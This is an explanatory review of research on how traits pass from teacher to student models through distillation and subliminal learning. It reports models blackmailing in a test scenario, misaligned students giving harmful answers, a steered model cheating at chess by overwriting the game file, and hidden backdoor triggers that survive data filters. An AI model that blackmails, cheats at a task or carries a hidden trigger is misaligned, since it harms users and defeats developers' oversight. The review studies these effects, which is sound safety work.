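Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Gemini, because Google doesn't release its base models or its SFT data. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) therefore set up a cheaper version with open models. The teacher answers 20,000 prompts drawn from the same distribution as Olmo 3's SFT prompts, and a student from a different company trains on the answers. The training uses LoRA, which leaves the student's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For the emotion experiment, generating the answers cost about $3 and a training run cost about $30.

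In the blackmail experiment, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails nearly every time in a version of Anthropic's test where the model's goal conflicts with the plans of the company in the scenario. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a chat model with 120 billion parameters that rarely blackmails in that test. Conmy then either deleted the 844 prompts that appeared to involve roleplay or had Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B answer them instead of Gemma.

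| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Nemotron before training | 4.7% |
| Nemotron trained on all of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| The same, with the roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same, with the roleplay prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B itself | 2.0% |

The roleplay prompts are only 4.2% of the data, so this agrees closely with the DeepMind result. The rise is too large to be a sampling accident. The rate before training comes from 7 cases in 150, which is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 9%. The three students trained on all of Gemma's answers ranged from 21% to 31%.

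However, the comparison is with Nemotron before this fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's safety training even when the data is harmless. A control student taught by a model that doesn't blackmail would show how much of the rise comes from that. The student in the fourth row is a partial check, because it went through the same training, with Gemma's answers to nearly all the prompts, and reached only 8.7%. Damage from fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to explain most of the increase, unless Qwen's replacement answers happened to repair it.

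Two other students didn't learn to blackmail. Qwen3.5-9B-Base blackmailed in at most 1% of its attempts after training on Gemma's answers. It engaged with the scenario, and in one example it set the emails about the affair aside as personal and sent a single message about strategy. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B produced at most one case in 30, but this is weak evidence about inheritance because in one version of the test it wrote up to 80 emails in the names of all the characters, and in another nearly half of its responses broke down into gibberish.

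The failure with Qwen is harder to explain. Nemotron was already a chat model, but any advantage this gave it in using the email tool or thinking through the situation is a weak explanation, because Conmy found that both students used the tool inconsistently and both engaged with the scenario. The result does show that a blackmailing teacher isn't enough to pass on the trait, even when the student can follow the story.

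### Negative emotion and the teacher's name

Gemma 3 27B expresses unusually strong distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Conmy trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on Gemma's answers after deleting every example whose prompt or answer a rater scored 1 or higher out of 10 for negative emotion. The filter removed 1,011 of the 20,000 examples. The trained model still averaged 0.68 on the ten-point scale.

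To make the filter stricter, Conmy ran the rater several times and deleted every example that any run flagged. This roughly doubled the number of deleted examples, to 1,988, but the student's average fell only to 0.63, and the ranges across training runs overlapped. Most of the 977 additional deletions were borderline, and 93% of them never scored above 2 out of 10.

A control student, taught by Llama 3.1 70B, showed less negative emotion than either of Gemma's students. Longer answers give a rater more chances to find negative emotion, so Conmy also divided the scores by the length of the text, and Gemma's students still scored higher. But the inherited emotion is much milder than the teacher's. Most of the replies that show it scored 1 or 2, with only an occasional outburst such as "My mind is going around the drain".

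The teacher clearly mattered in this experiment but made little difference to negative emotion in the DeepMind study. The choice of models may explain the difference. Conmy picked one of the most distressed teachers available and a student from a different family. DeepMind's student was a Gemini base model that seems to have leaned toward negative emotion before any SFT, which would make a teacher's influence harder to detect.

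Conmy also tested whether the student showed distress because it had learned to identify as Gemma. If a few answers in the SFT data mention Gemma or Google, the student might learn to identify as Gemma and then behave the way Gemma is described in its pretraining data, including showing distress. Conmy deleted every answer that contained "Google", "Gemma", "DeepMind" or the name of one of Google's earlier chatbots, and trained the student again. The new student no longer tended to identify itself as Gemma when asked who it was, but it showed just as much distress as before, so the distress did not depend on identifying as Gemma.

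### Denials about China

The third trait was a tendency to deny well-documented facts that the Chinese government censors, such as facts about Tiananmen or the Uyghurs. Qwen3.5-9B, the teacher, actively denies about 44% of such facts in a set of 90 questions. The student was the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, because Qwen's own base model already showed much of the censorship. A classifier found only 4 China-sensitive examples among the 20,000, and Conmy deleted them. The student then denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% for the untrained Llama.

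That 1% makes the evidence for the effect look somewhat stronger than it is. A base model may deny few facts because it asserts little. A small student that has learned to answer confidently could also deny some facts out of ignorance. The data contained almost nothing about China, but it may have contained answers on politics in general. Conmy mentions follow-up work that points to those answers as a possible cause.

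Which model answered the prompts again had a large effect. Conmy wrote 660 additional prompts about China and added them to the training data, where they made up about 3% of the enlarged data set. The student's rate of false denials rose to 48% when Qwen answered these prompts and fell to about 5% when Gemma 3 27B answered them honestly.

A test with another Chinese teacher gave a very different result. The company CTGT trained students on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, on the theory that they would inherit some of its censorship, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (2026). CTGT's account, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, describes 152 pairs of questions, each with one about China and one about a comparable subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor. Four models rated the answers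 from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the two kinds of question differed by 45 points, while every student stayed within one point of the model it had started from.

A lack of material about China can't explain the difference, because neither company's students had much of it. The difference may arise because GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, is a finished chat model that already has its own way of answering political questions. A Llama base model doesn't have one yet, so it may adopt its teacher's. This can't be a general rule, because Nemotron was also a finished chat model and still picked up the blackmail behavior. The teachers, training data and scoring also differed, and the two tests don't show which difference mattered.

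### How reliable the measurements are

Both studies are informal posts, and the DeepMind team calls its results preliminary. The DeepMind post describes only one training run for each mixture of answers. Single runs are least reliable for blackmail, which varied noisily between random mixtures, and for the smallest groups of prompts. For example, chance could explain part of the effect of the 89 WildGuardMix answers. Conmy used three training runs for the main blackmail result and five for most of the emotion results.

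Automated raters decide both which prompts belong to a group and whether the student shows the trait. If a rater misses some of the relevant prompts, those examples stay in the training data and deletion looks less effective than it is. But the replacement experiment would also keep the teacher's answers to those prompts, so this error alone can't explain why replacement works and deletion doesn't.

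Conmy also could not reproduce date confusion as a trait. He gave 64 documents dated 2026 to each of eleven Gemma and Gemini models, and the rater found no date confusion in the 704 answers. The models included Gemini 3 Flash, in which the DeepMind team had found the trait. The test may have been too small or too easy to bring it out, and Conmy did not pursue it further.

### What could carry the trait past a filter?

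The DeepMind team began with a list of possible explanations, and the experiments tell against some of them more strongly than others.

The same Gemini base model lost both date confusion and blackmail when other models wrote the answers in its SFT data, which means pretraining had not fixed these traits firmly enough for any SFT data to bring them out. Conmy's student models also acquired traits that were rare or absent before training. Pretraining can still make a trait easier to bring out, as it seems to do for negative emotion in Gemini.

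Another explanation is that the SFT prompts leave the behaviour unsettled. If no training example covers how to react to repeated criticism, the student falls back on what it learned in pretraining, and deleting examples leaves even more situations uncovered. This fits the DeepMind team's finding that negative emotion depended more on the prompts and the base model than on the teacher. It can't explain why students trained on the same prompts differed in blackmail and date confusion. But it may still help explain why deletion fails, because a student without any roleplay examples probably takes its roleplay behaviour from the teacher's other answers.

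Subliminal learning would get a trait past any filter based on content. But the researchers who introduced it on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog found it only when teacher and student shared a base model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different initializations, according to the Google DeepMind team, and Conmy's teachers and students come from different companies, so the original form of subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation in either case.

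The most ordinary explanation is that mild examples get through the filter and together teach the stronger behaviour. A slightly apologetic answer may not count as negative emotion, but training on thousands of them could teach a model to express it. Date confusion rises smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, as one would expect if this were true. However, Conmy's stricter filter removed nearly a thousand more borderline examples and hardly helped, which is evidence against this explanation. That evidence isn't decisive, since the same kind of rater may keep missing the same kind of example.

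Tang and Yen's experiment with students trained on correct answers to science questions makes this explanation harder to defend, at least for one trait. Two of the teachers were versions of Qwen3-32B, one fine-tuned to be more willing to accept a risk of harm to people when that served a business goal, and the other to be less willing. Both answered the same questions. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harmful option in 28% of test scenarios after learning from the first teacher, 52% after learning from the second, and 45% after learning from the unmodified Qwen3-32B.

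It's hard to see how a correct answer to a chemistry question could contain even a mild example of accepting harm. The two teachers also started from the same model and trained on the same scenarios, so the comparison is much better controlled than most of Conmy's. Replacing the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified teacher's made students avoid harm more often, and replacing answers also helped in the other two studies. But the effect depends on the pair of models. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with versions of Mistral-Small as teachers, the Granite students barely differed.

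### Does the student infer a whole character?

The remaining explanation is that the student learns the trait from the answers as a whole rather than from particular examples. It infers what kind of assistant would write them all, then behaves as that assistant would. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this view in general terms. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, or *personas*, because predicting text by a person or a fictional figure requires some idea of how they think. Later training selects and refines one of these, the assistant. Each training example raises the weight of the personas likely to give that answer.

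The main evidence comes from models that generalize in surprising ways. For example, models trained to write insecure code can express a wish to harm people, although nothing in the code mentions it. A person who plants security holes on purpose is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious persona more probable. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the wider change in behaviour doesn't occur.

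The explanation becomes clearer when written as a sum. Suppose there are only two candidate personas, $A$, which has the unwanted trait, and $B$, which doesn't. For training data $D$ made up of prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_i \ln\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i\mid x_i, B)}.$$

Even answers that have nothing to do with the trait add a term to the sum. In an invented example, a developer deletes 540 of 10,000 answers, and each of the remaining 9,460 is only 0.1% more likely to come from $A$ than from $B$. Their terms add up to about 9.5, so together these answers are nearly 13,000 times as likely to come from $A$ as from $B$. A filter would have no reason to remove any of them, because no single answer looks suspicious.

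Replacement could still work on this account. The 540 new answers would have to cancel the effect of the other 9,460, so each would need about eighteen times the effect of one of the others, in the opposite direction. That isn't implausible for answers that deal directly with the behaviour.

In one version of this idea, the student recognizes its teacher by name and acts on what it has read about that teacher. Marks and colleagues describe a case of this, in which a model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, and then responded in German when told to be Pangolin. The self-identity test rules this version out for Conmy's student, which stayed distressed after it had stopped calling itself Gemma. But a persona doesn't need a name, and the student could still have inferred a nervous, self-critical assistant from the way Gemma writes.

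The DeepMind results are harder to explain if the student chooses between complete personas. If it were inferring a single "Gemini" character, the character's traits should appear and disappear together. But blackmail and date confusion depended on the teacher, while negative emotion hardly did. Replacing Gemini's roleplay answers removed blackmail but lowered date confusion no more than replacing the same number of answers at random would have. If the student does infer a character, it seems to infer it trait by trait, and a few well-chosen answers can change one trait without changing most of the others.

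## How can a trait pass through data that have nothing to do with it?

Gemma's answers are ordinary prose, so a student could pick up an anxious manner from phrasing that no filter flags. A list of three-digit numbers has far less room for such cues. Yet when Alex Cloud and colleagues trained students only on such lists, the students still came to prefer the teacher's favourite animal. They released the work in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Other groups have since found the same kind of transfer for harmful behaviour, skills and images.

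### The owl experiment

The teacher was GPT-4.1, a chat model from OpenAI. Cloud and colleagues gave it a love of owls with a *system prompt*, an instruction that a model reads before every request, and then had it write number sequences. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with smaller open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They asked the teacher to continue a list such as 378, 232, 489, 550 with more three-digit numbers. A filter removed every answer that had the wrong format or contained anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then used ordinary SFT to train a copy of the original model, which never saw the system prompt, on the remaining lists, using 10,000 lists per teacher. They asked each student about its favourite animal in 50 differently worded questions, 100 times each, and counted the answers that named the teacher's favourite.

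According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models trained on number lists written by GPT-4.1 mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students trained on number lists from a teacher with no favourite did so 12% of the time, so the difference comes from the teacher's preference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

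It's less clear that the student learns to *love* owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared students of teachers that loved something with students of teachers that hated it. When asked which animal they love, students named cats 42% of the time if their teacher loved cats and 39% if it hated them, compared with 8% for the original model. But students called crimson their favourite colour 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it. So in some cases a student may mainly become more likely to mention cats, which looks like affection when the question is about favourites.

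Counting a single word can also miss part of the change. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested 30 colours and found that students became more likely to name both the teacher's colour and similar colours. Amjith and colleagues found that "hawk" gained more than "eagle" in students of a teacher that preferred eagles.

The effect can weaken or disappear when the setup changes. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the questions came with the system prompt from its training. Without a system prompt, it did so in 13%, not far above the original model's 9%. The team found no effect in Llama 3.1, and none in Qwen when training updated all the weights instead of a LoRA addition. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 result depends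 on the same conditions. The 60% figure shows how strong the effect can be in one model, but it would be a mistake to treat it as typical.

### Misaligned teachers

A *misaligned* model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by giving harmful advice. Cloud and colleagues also had a misaligned teacher write number lists, and they removed numbers with negative associations (presumably including 666). A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers. When the researchers asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Students also became misaligned when trained on a misaligned teacher's code or on its reasoning text, the working that a model writes out before it answers.

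Neither news account gives how often these alarming examples occurred. Askin and colleagues measured rates in a different setting and compared three ways of training the student. Each teacher had learned to give one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice or misleading summaries of financial documents. Each student started from the same original model as its teacher and learned from the teacher on 240 everyday prompts about 29 subjects.

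For SFT and soft-label distillation, the teacher wrote five answers to each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them from 0 to 100 for alignment (whether an answer is safe, truthful and helpful) and for coherence. The team kept those that scored above 60 on both. For on-policy distillation, the students wrote their own answers to the same prompts. In the final tests, an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

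| Share of misaligned answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 52.1% | 49.8% | 46.5% |
| Students, SFT | 29.8% | 27.1% | 26.3% |
| Students, soft-label distillation | 39.9% | 39.7% | 36.0% |
| Students, on-policy distillation | 41.2% | 38.9% | 36.5% |

Soft labels passed on more of the trait than SFT did, as expected, since they carry more information. The on-policy result is more surprising because these students never train on anything the teacher wrote. It also seems to conflict with the planted-error experiment by Li, Jiang and colleagues, in which on-policy distillation barely passed on the error, even though both that experiment and Askin and colleagues used reverse KL. The students' starting points may explain the difference, since reverse KL has only a weak effect on behavior that a student almost never produces. Careless advice involves many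 small choices of wording, and for many of them the student may already have given substantial probability to more than one option.

The team tested whether on-policy training had reinforced the few harmful answers that the student happened to write. They filtered the student's answers during training, which removed 15% to 20% of them, but the rates hardly changed. Llama students reached 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it.

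Everyday advice is a poor example of unrelated data, though, because a reply about a troubled marriage can score 65 for alignment and still be somewhat misaligned. Mathematics answers have less room for such content, and training on them transmitted much less misalignment. On a smaller set of tests, Llama students trained by SFT gave misaligned answers 58% of the time after training on answers to everyday prompts and 26% after training on mathematics, even though the mathematics set contained over six times as many answers. For soft-label distillation, the rates were 72% and 32%. The original model's rate was 6.7%.

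Soft-label distillation raised the rate to 22% even when the text was the mathematics dataset's own reference solutions. The teacher had written none of that text, so it could influence the student only through its probabilities. But the 22% is compared with the original model's rate, not a control student's, so some of the rise may come from fine-tuning itself.

Distillation also allows one model to act as the teacher while another writes the text. One Qwen teacher had learned to give harmful medical tutoring. Its students averaged 52.8% misaligned answers over four tests when they trained on its own text, and 51.7% when the text came from a model that wrote misleading sports summaries. When the sports model was the teacher and the medical model wrote the text, the students averaged 12.8%. With soft labels, then, the teacher largely determines which bad behaviour the student acquires, while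 the choice of prompts affects how much of it the student picks up.

Askin and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, having already misaligned students learn from the original, well-behaved model. After training on the everyday prompts, the Llama students' rate of misaligned answers fell from 75% to 0.4%. Even soft-label distillation on 800 of the harmful answers that had misaligned them reduced the rate to 3.3%. This works because the well-behaved teacher gives harmful continuations a low probability, so training on its probabilities makes the student less likely to produce the harmful text it is processing.

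Good behaviour therefore passed almost completely, while bad behaviour passed only in part. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive safety training before the harmful fine-tuning makes them easier to restore than to corrupt. The tests also differed in that the team filtered the misaligned teachers' answers but kept all of the aligned teacher's, so under SFT the restored students trained on visibly good advice.

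### Skills, triggers and cheating

One sentence in a system prompt is enough to give a model a preference for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated traits can also pass through unrelated data. In each of their four experiments, the teacher and student came from the same Qwen base model.

| Trait | Training data | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
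|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical function ($R^2$) | Word lists and general answers, with the teacher's probabilities | 0.27 (linear fit) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Letter counting (accuracy) | General answers, text only | 27.3% (original model) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French after a female name | Number lists, with the teacher's probabilities | 0.0% (male name or none) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
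| Cheating at chess | Number lists, with the teacher's probabilities | 10.9% (original model) | 58.3% | Nearly always |

The numerical function turns four whole numbers into four others. It is defined by a small neural network with random weights, so it can't have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The teacher learned the function from 50,000 examples. It then generated 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to general instructions, and the team removed everything that contained a digit or a word from the original task. The student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, and the team masked digits and number words in those probabilities too.

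The measure of success was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{mean}}}.$$

$E_{\text{model}}$ adds up the squared differences between the model's answers and the correct outputs. $E_{\text{mean}}$ is the same total for a guesser that always gives the average correct output. That guesser scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The best linear formula scores 0.27, so the student, which scores 0.38, learned something about the function's curved parts.

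However, that is the best result from three random networks. The other two students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear fits for their networks. All three students clearly learned something about the functions, but the evidence that they learned more than a linear approximation is weak.

The result also depended on the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on the sampled text alone didn't learn the function and scored 0.00. It did learn the answer format from the text, giving the required four numbers for every question, while the original model did so in only 0.1% of cases.

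Skill at counting letters passed from teacher to student through text alone. The team taught a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at letter counting, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. The student reached 59.8% when the team restricted both models' LoRA training to the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The original model could already count letters to some extent, so the training may have strengthened an existing skill, which is probably easier than passing on a new one. The best system prompt telling the original model how to count raised its score to only 29.8%.

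The third experiment tested a backdoor. The teacher answered in French when a prompt included a female name and in English otherwise. Its students trained on number lists, which contained neither names nor French, and still answered in French after 23.5% of female names and never after male ones. The rate varied widely among the three students, from 15.0% to 38.8%. The overall rate was almost as high (20.2%) for female names that the teacher hadn't trained on. The team had kept only the half of the lists that were most characteristic of the teacher, which a developer would have no reason to do.

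Sampled text could also carry the backdoor, but it took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, from a teacher the team had built differently. The student trained on those lists peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

In the chess experiment, a model plays against a strong chess program and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that stores the position. The researchers steered a teacher toward cheating by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and the teacher won 90.6% of its games. Three students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of games, and won 43.2% of games on average. Control students trained on lists from the unsteered model, or from models steered in random directions, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games. The rates are rough because each student played 64 games, but the gap is much too wide to be due to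 chance. All the students trained on probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lists alone would have been enough.

Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, but don't claim it is common. The backdoor depended on restricting LoRA to the attention layers, which isn't standard practice. When teacher and student trained with the same size of LoRA on all layers, the student used French in at most 1% of its answers.

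### From number lists to images

Amjith and colleagues worked with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts both text and images. They trained students on number lists alone, from teachers that loved one of 35 animals, colours, patterns, art styles or objects. They then showed the students images that had nothing to do with the trait, such as clouds, and examined the models' internal representations. For a trait $t$, they defined the shift as

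$$\Delta_t = \frac{\langle \bar{h}_S - \bar{h}_{\text{ref}},\ \hat{d}_t \rangle}{\lVert d_t \rVert}.$$

Here $\bar{h}_S$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}$ are the student's and the original model's average representations of the unrelated images. The vector $d_t$ runs from images of other things of the same kind to images of the trait, and $\hat{d}_t$ is $d_t$ scaled to length 1. A shift of 1 would mean that the average representation had moved the whole distance from, say, pictures of other animals to pictures of cats.

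Of 56 students, 53 shifted toward their own trait. The average for animals and colours was 5.4%, and control students, whose teacher had no preference, stayed close to zero. All 18 students in a second model family, Molmo2, also shifted.

The students could also influence the pictures made by an image generator, Qwen-Image. It uses the same language model to process its prompts, so Amjith and colleagues replaced that part with a student. With a cat student, the share of pictures showing a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." With an owl student, the share showing an owl rose by 7.9 points for "A creature of the night." For some of these estimates, the true effect could be close to zero. No colour, pattern or style rose by as much as one point. The team's explanation is that a colour depends mainly on how the generator processes one word, such as "dress",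 while training had changed the student's representation of every word in much the same way.

Students of teachers that hated cats also produced more cats, though fewer than students of cat-lovers did. As in the text experiments, students mostly picked up the teacher's topic. For one prompt, the share of cats rose by 21 percentage points in two cat students with fully trained weights, compared with 10 in LoRA students. This is some evidence that subliminal learning is not only an artefact of LoRA.

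The same language model processes both the words and the images, so when training on numbers changes its weights, that affects both.

### Can a filter prove that data are unrelated to a trait?

All of these experiments rely on a filter to show that the data are unrelated to the trait. According to *Mechanist* (2026), researchers usually discard examples with formatting defects or possible semantic links to the trait. But someone has to decide what counts as a possible link, and a filter can only show that the data lack what it was designed to detect, so a sceptic can always reply that it missed a semantic link.

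The reply is somewhat persuasive when the data are prose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. To pick up a trait, a student whose weights are unrelated to the teacher's seems to need something in the text that any model could interpret.

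It's much harder to explain the arbitrary function this way. Random weights define it, so no English word is associated with it, and there was no hidden meaning for the filter to miss. All three students still did far better than a model that always guesses the average. The letter-counting answers are also hard to explain this way. If they contained readable hints about counting, training on them should have helped a student from another company, but Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5% after training on them and 9.3% after training on the control answers.

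Part of the disagreement comes from the word "unrelated". If students of an owl-loving teacher end up different from students of a neutral teacher, their training data must have differed in some way. Data that transmit a trait are therefore always statistically related to it, even if no person could see the connection.

The data may be related to the trait only through how often certain outputs appear. In an invented example, a neutral teacher includes the number 87 in 1.0% of its lists, and a teacher that loves owls includes it in 1.3%. A filter that checks one list at a time can't detect this difference. But in 100,000 lists from each teacher, 87 appears in about 1,000 of the neutral teacher's lists and 1,300 of the owl-lover's, a difference that would almost never arise by chance.

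Processing the data with a model may reveal a connection that people can't see. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, warn that standard audits of training data would miss the signal. But when they steered a teacher with a vector, the gradients produced by its data were correlated with that vector. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists other methods that pick out the subliminal part of a mixed dataset. Whether data are unrelated to a trait therefore depends on the particular model as well as the dataset, and reading the examples can't settle it.

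Training a trial student on the filtered data can also mislead, although it seems a more decisive check. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to always answer in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for prompts that all contained the same user name. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for prompts that lacked the name. A student trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt included the name, and never otherwise.

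Clarke and colleagues suggest that the first student could not tell whether German went with the name or with the number task. The ordinary lists showed that the task alone didn't require German, which left the name as the cue. So a dataset can pass a filter and a trial run and still transmit a trait once a developer combines it with other data. This makes it more important to know which model generated a dataset. Cloud and colleagues advise safety evaluators to examine the origins of models and training data as well as a model's behaviour.

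## What carries the hidden signal?

An owl-loving teacher writes some numbers slightly more often than a neutral teacher. It isn't obvious why a student that copies this habit would also come to prefer owls. Cloud and colleagues gave an explanation that needs only basic calculus and applies to any neural network. Their explanation doesn't identify which numbers matter or what changes inside the student, so other researchers have looked for the signal in the tokens of the training data and in the student's internal activations.

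### One step of imitation

Suppose the student starts with weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has weights $\theta_0 + d$, where $d$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For one training input, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, calculated at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs on this input then differ from the student's by approximately $Jd$. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

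$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J d, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad d \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the training input is about. If $Jd = 0$, the trait made no difference to the teacher's outputs on that input, and the student doesn't move along $d$ at all. Language models use a different loss, but the same result holds on average over the text the teacher samples, with each token's contribution weighted by its probability.

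If the teacher acquired its trait in a single gradient step, $d$ points in the direction that lowers the teacher's loss fastest. A student that moves partly along $d$ therefore lowers that loss too, even though it is training on something else. Kitkana and Arora (2026) point out in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that Cloud and colleagues' theory assumes this single step.

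A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. The teacher's weights started at (1, 1) and moved to (1.6, 0.8). Student A's weights also start at (1, 1), while student B's start at (1, 2). Each student takes one step of size 0.5 on the single training input (1, 1).

| Model | Weights | Output on training input (1, 1) | Output on unseen input (1, 0) | Output on unseen input (0, 1) |
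|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (1.6, 0.8) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Student A, before | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Student A, after | (1.2, 1.2) | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Student B, before | (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Student B, after | (0.7, 1.7) | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Student A's output on the training input is 0.4 too low, so the step adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to each weight. Student B's output is 0.6 too high, so the step subtracts 0.3 from each. Both students now match the teacher exactly on the training input, but on (1, 0) student A has moved toward the teacher's output of 1.6 and student B has moved away from it. Student B's error came mostly from its different starting point, and correcting it gave the student no information about how the teacher had changed.

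Even student A moves away from the teacher on the input (0, 1), where its output rises from 1 to 1.2 while the teacher's is 0.8. The guarantee applies to the student's movement as a whole ($d \cdot \Delta = 0.6 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.08$) but not to every behaviour, so a real student could pick up one of its teacher's new habits and move away from another. The effect also depends on the training input. Training student A on (1, 3) would change nothing, because it and the teacher already both output 4 on that input.

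### Does the alignment last?

The argument covers a single small step from a shared starting point, but training takes hundreds or thousands of steps. Kitkana and Arora used a small network from Cloud and colleagues to test whether the student keeps moving toward the trait. The network reads a picture of a handwritten digit and has thirteen outputs, ten for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten. The student starts from the same random weights and learns to match only the teacher's other three outputs, on pictures of random noise.

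The student never trained on pictures of digits, yet it classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across runs.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the imitation loss with the gradient that would directly improve digit classification. The two pointed partly the same way on 78% of the steps, but the overlap was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When they removed the overlap at every step where it was positive, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the students matched the three meaningless outputs as well as before. In this network, then, a small but persistent overlap explains nearly all of the transfer. Weakening it early in training didn't stop the transfer. Accuracy still reached 49% when a penalty held the student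 near its starting predictions at first and then gradually relaxed.

A language model is much larger, and nobody can write down the gradient for "prefers owls" as exactly as the one for classifying digits. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, used a substitute. They scored each number list $r$, written in reply to a prompt $p$, by how much more probable a model finds it with the trait's system prompt than with neutral ones:

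$$G(p, r) = \log P(r \mid s_{\text{trait}}, p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(r \mid s_k^{\text{neutral}}, p).$$

The expected score of a list written by the trait teacher is an average of KL divergences. It can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the system prompt changes what the teacher writes, though individual lists can still score below zero. This average corresponds to the squared length in the first-order argument.

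The team then calculated how far a single training step on each of 1,000 lists would move a student in the direction of the trait. This movement correlated weakly with the list's score, at 0.05 to 0.27 across two models and two traits. They also sorted the lists into ten groups by score and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. The groups' average scores correlated with the students' total movement at 0.77 to 0.85.

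Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that weak signals accumulate. But part of the increase comes from averaging, because the noise in individual lists largely cancels within a group. Another experiment gives better evidence that the movement causes the behaviour. When the team penalized movement in the trait's direction during training, the share of malicious answers fell from 29.6% to 6.5%. However, the score predicts behaviour poorly in some models. When the team trained Llama students on lists sorted by score, the students' rates of malicious answers hardly differed.

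### Entangled tokens

One proposal for how numbers could be connected to owls starts from the last layer of a language model, where each token in the vocabulary has a fixed vector $u_k$. The token's logit is $u_k \cdot h$, where the vector $h$ is the model's internal state. If $h$ shifts slightly toward the vector for "owl", by $\epsilon u_{\text{owl}}$, the logit of the number 087 changes by $\epsilon\, u_{087} \cdot u_{\text{owl}}$. This change would be zero if the two vectors were perpendicular, but a model has tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions, so not every pair can be perpendicular. The shift that raises the logit of "owl" therefore also raises the logits of some numbers, even though those numbers have nothing to do with owls.

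*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus et al., 2025) called such pairs *entangled tokens* and proposed that they carry the trait. A teacher that loves owls gives "owl" a higher probability, and so writes 087 a little more often. As the student learns to give 087 a higher probability, its probability for "owl" rises too.

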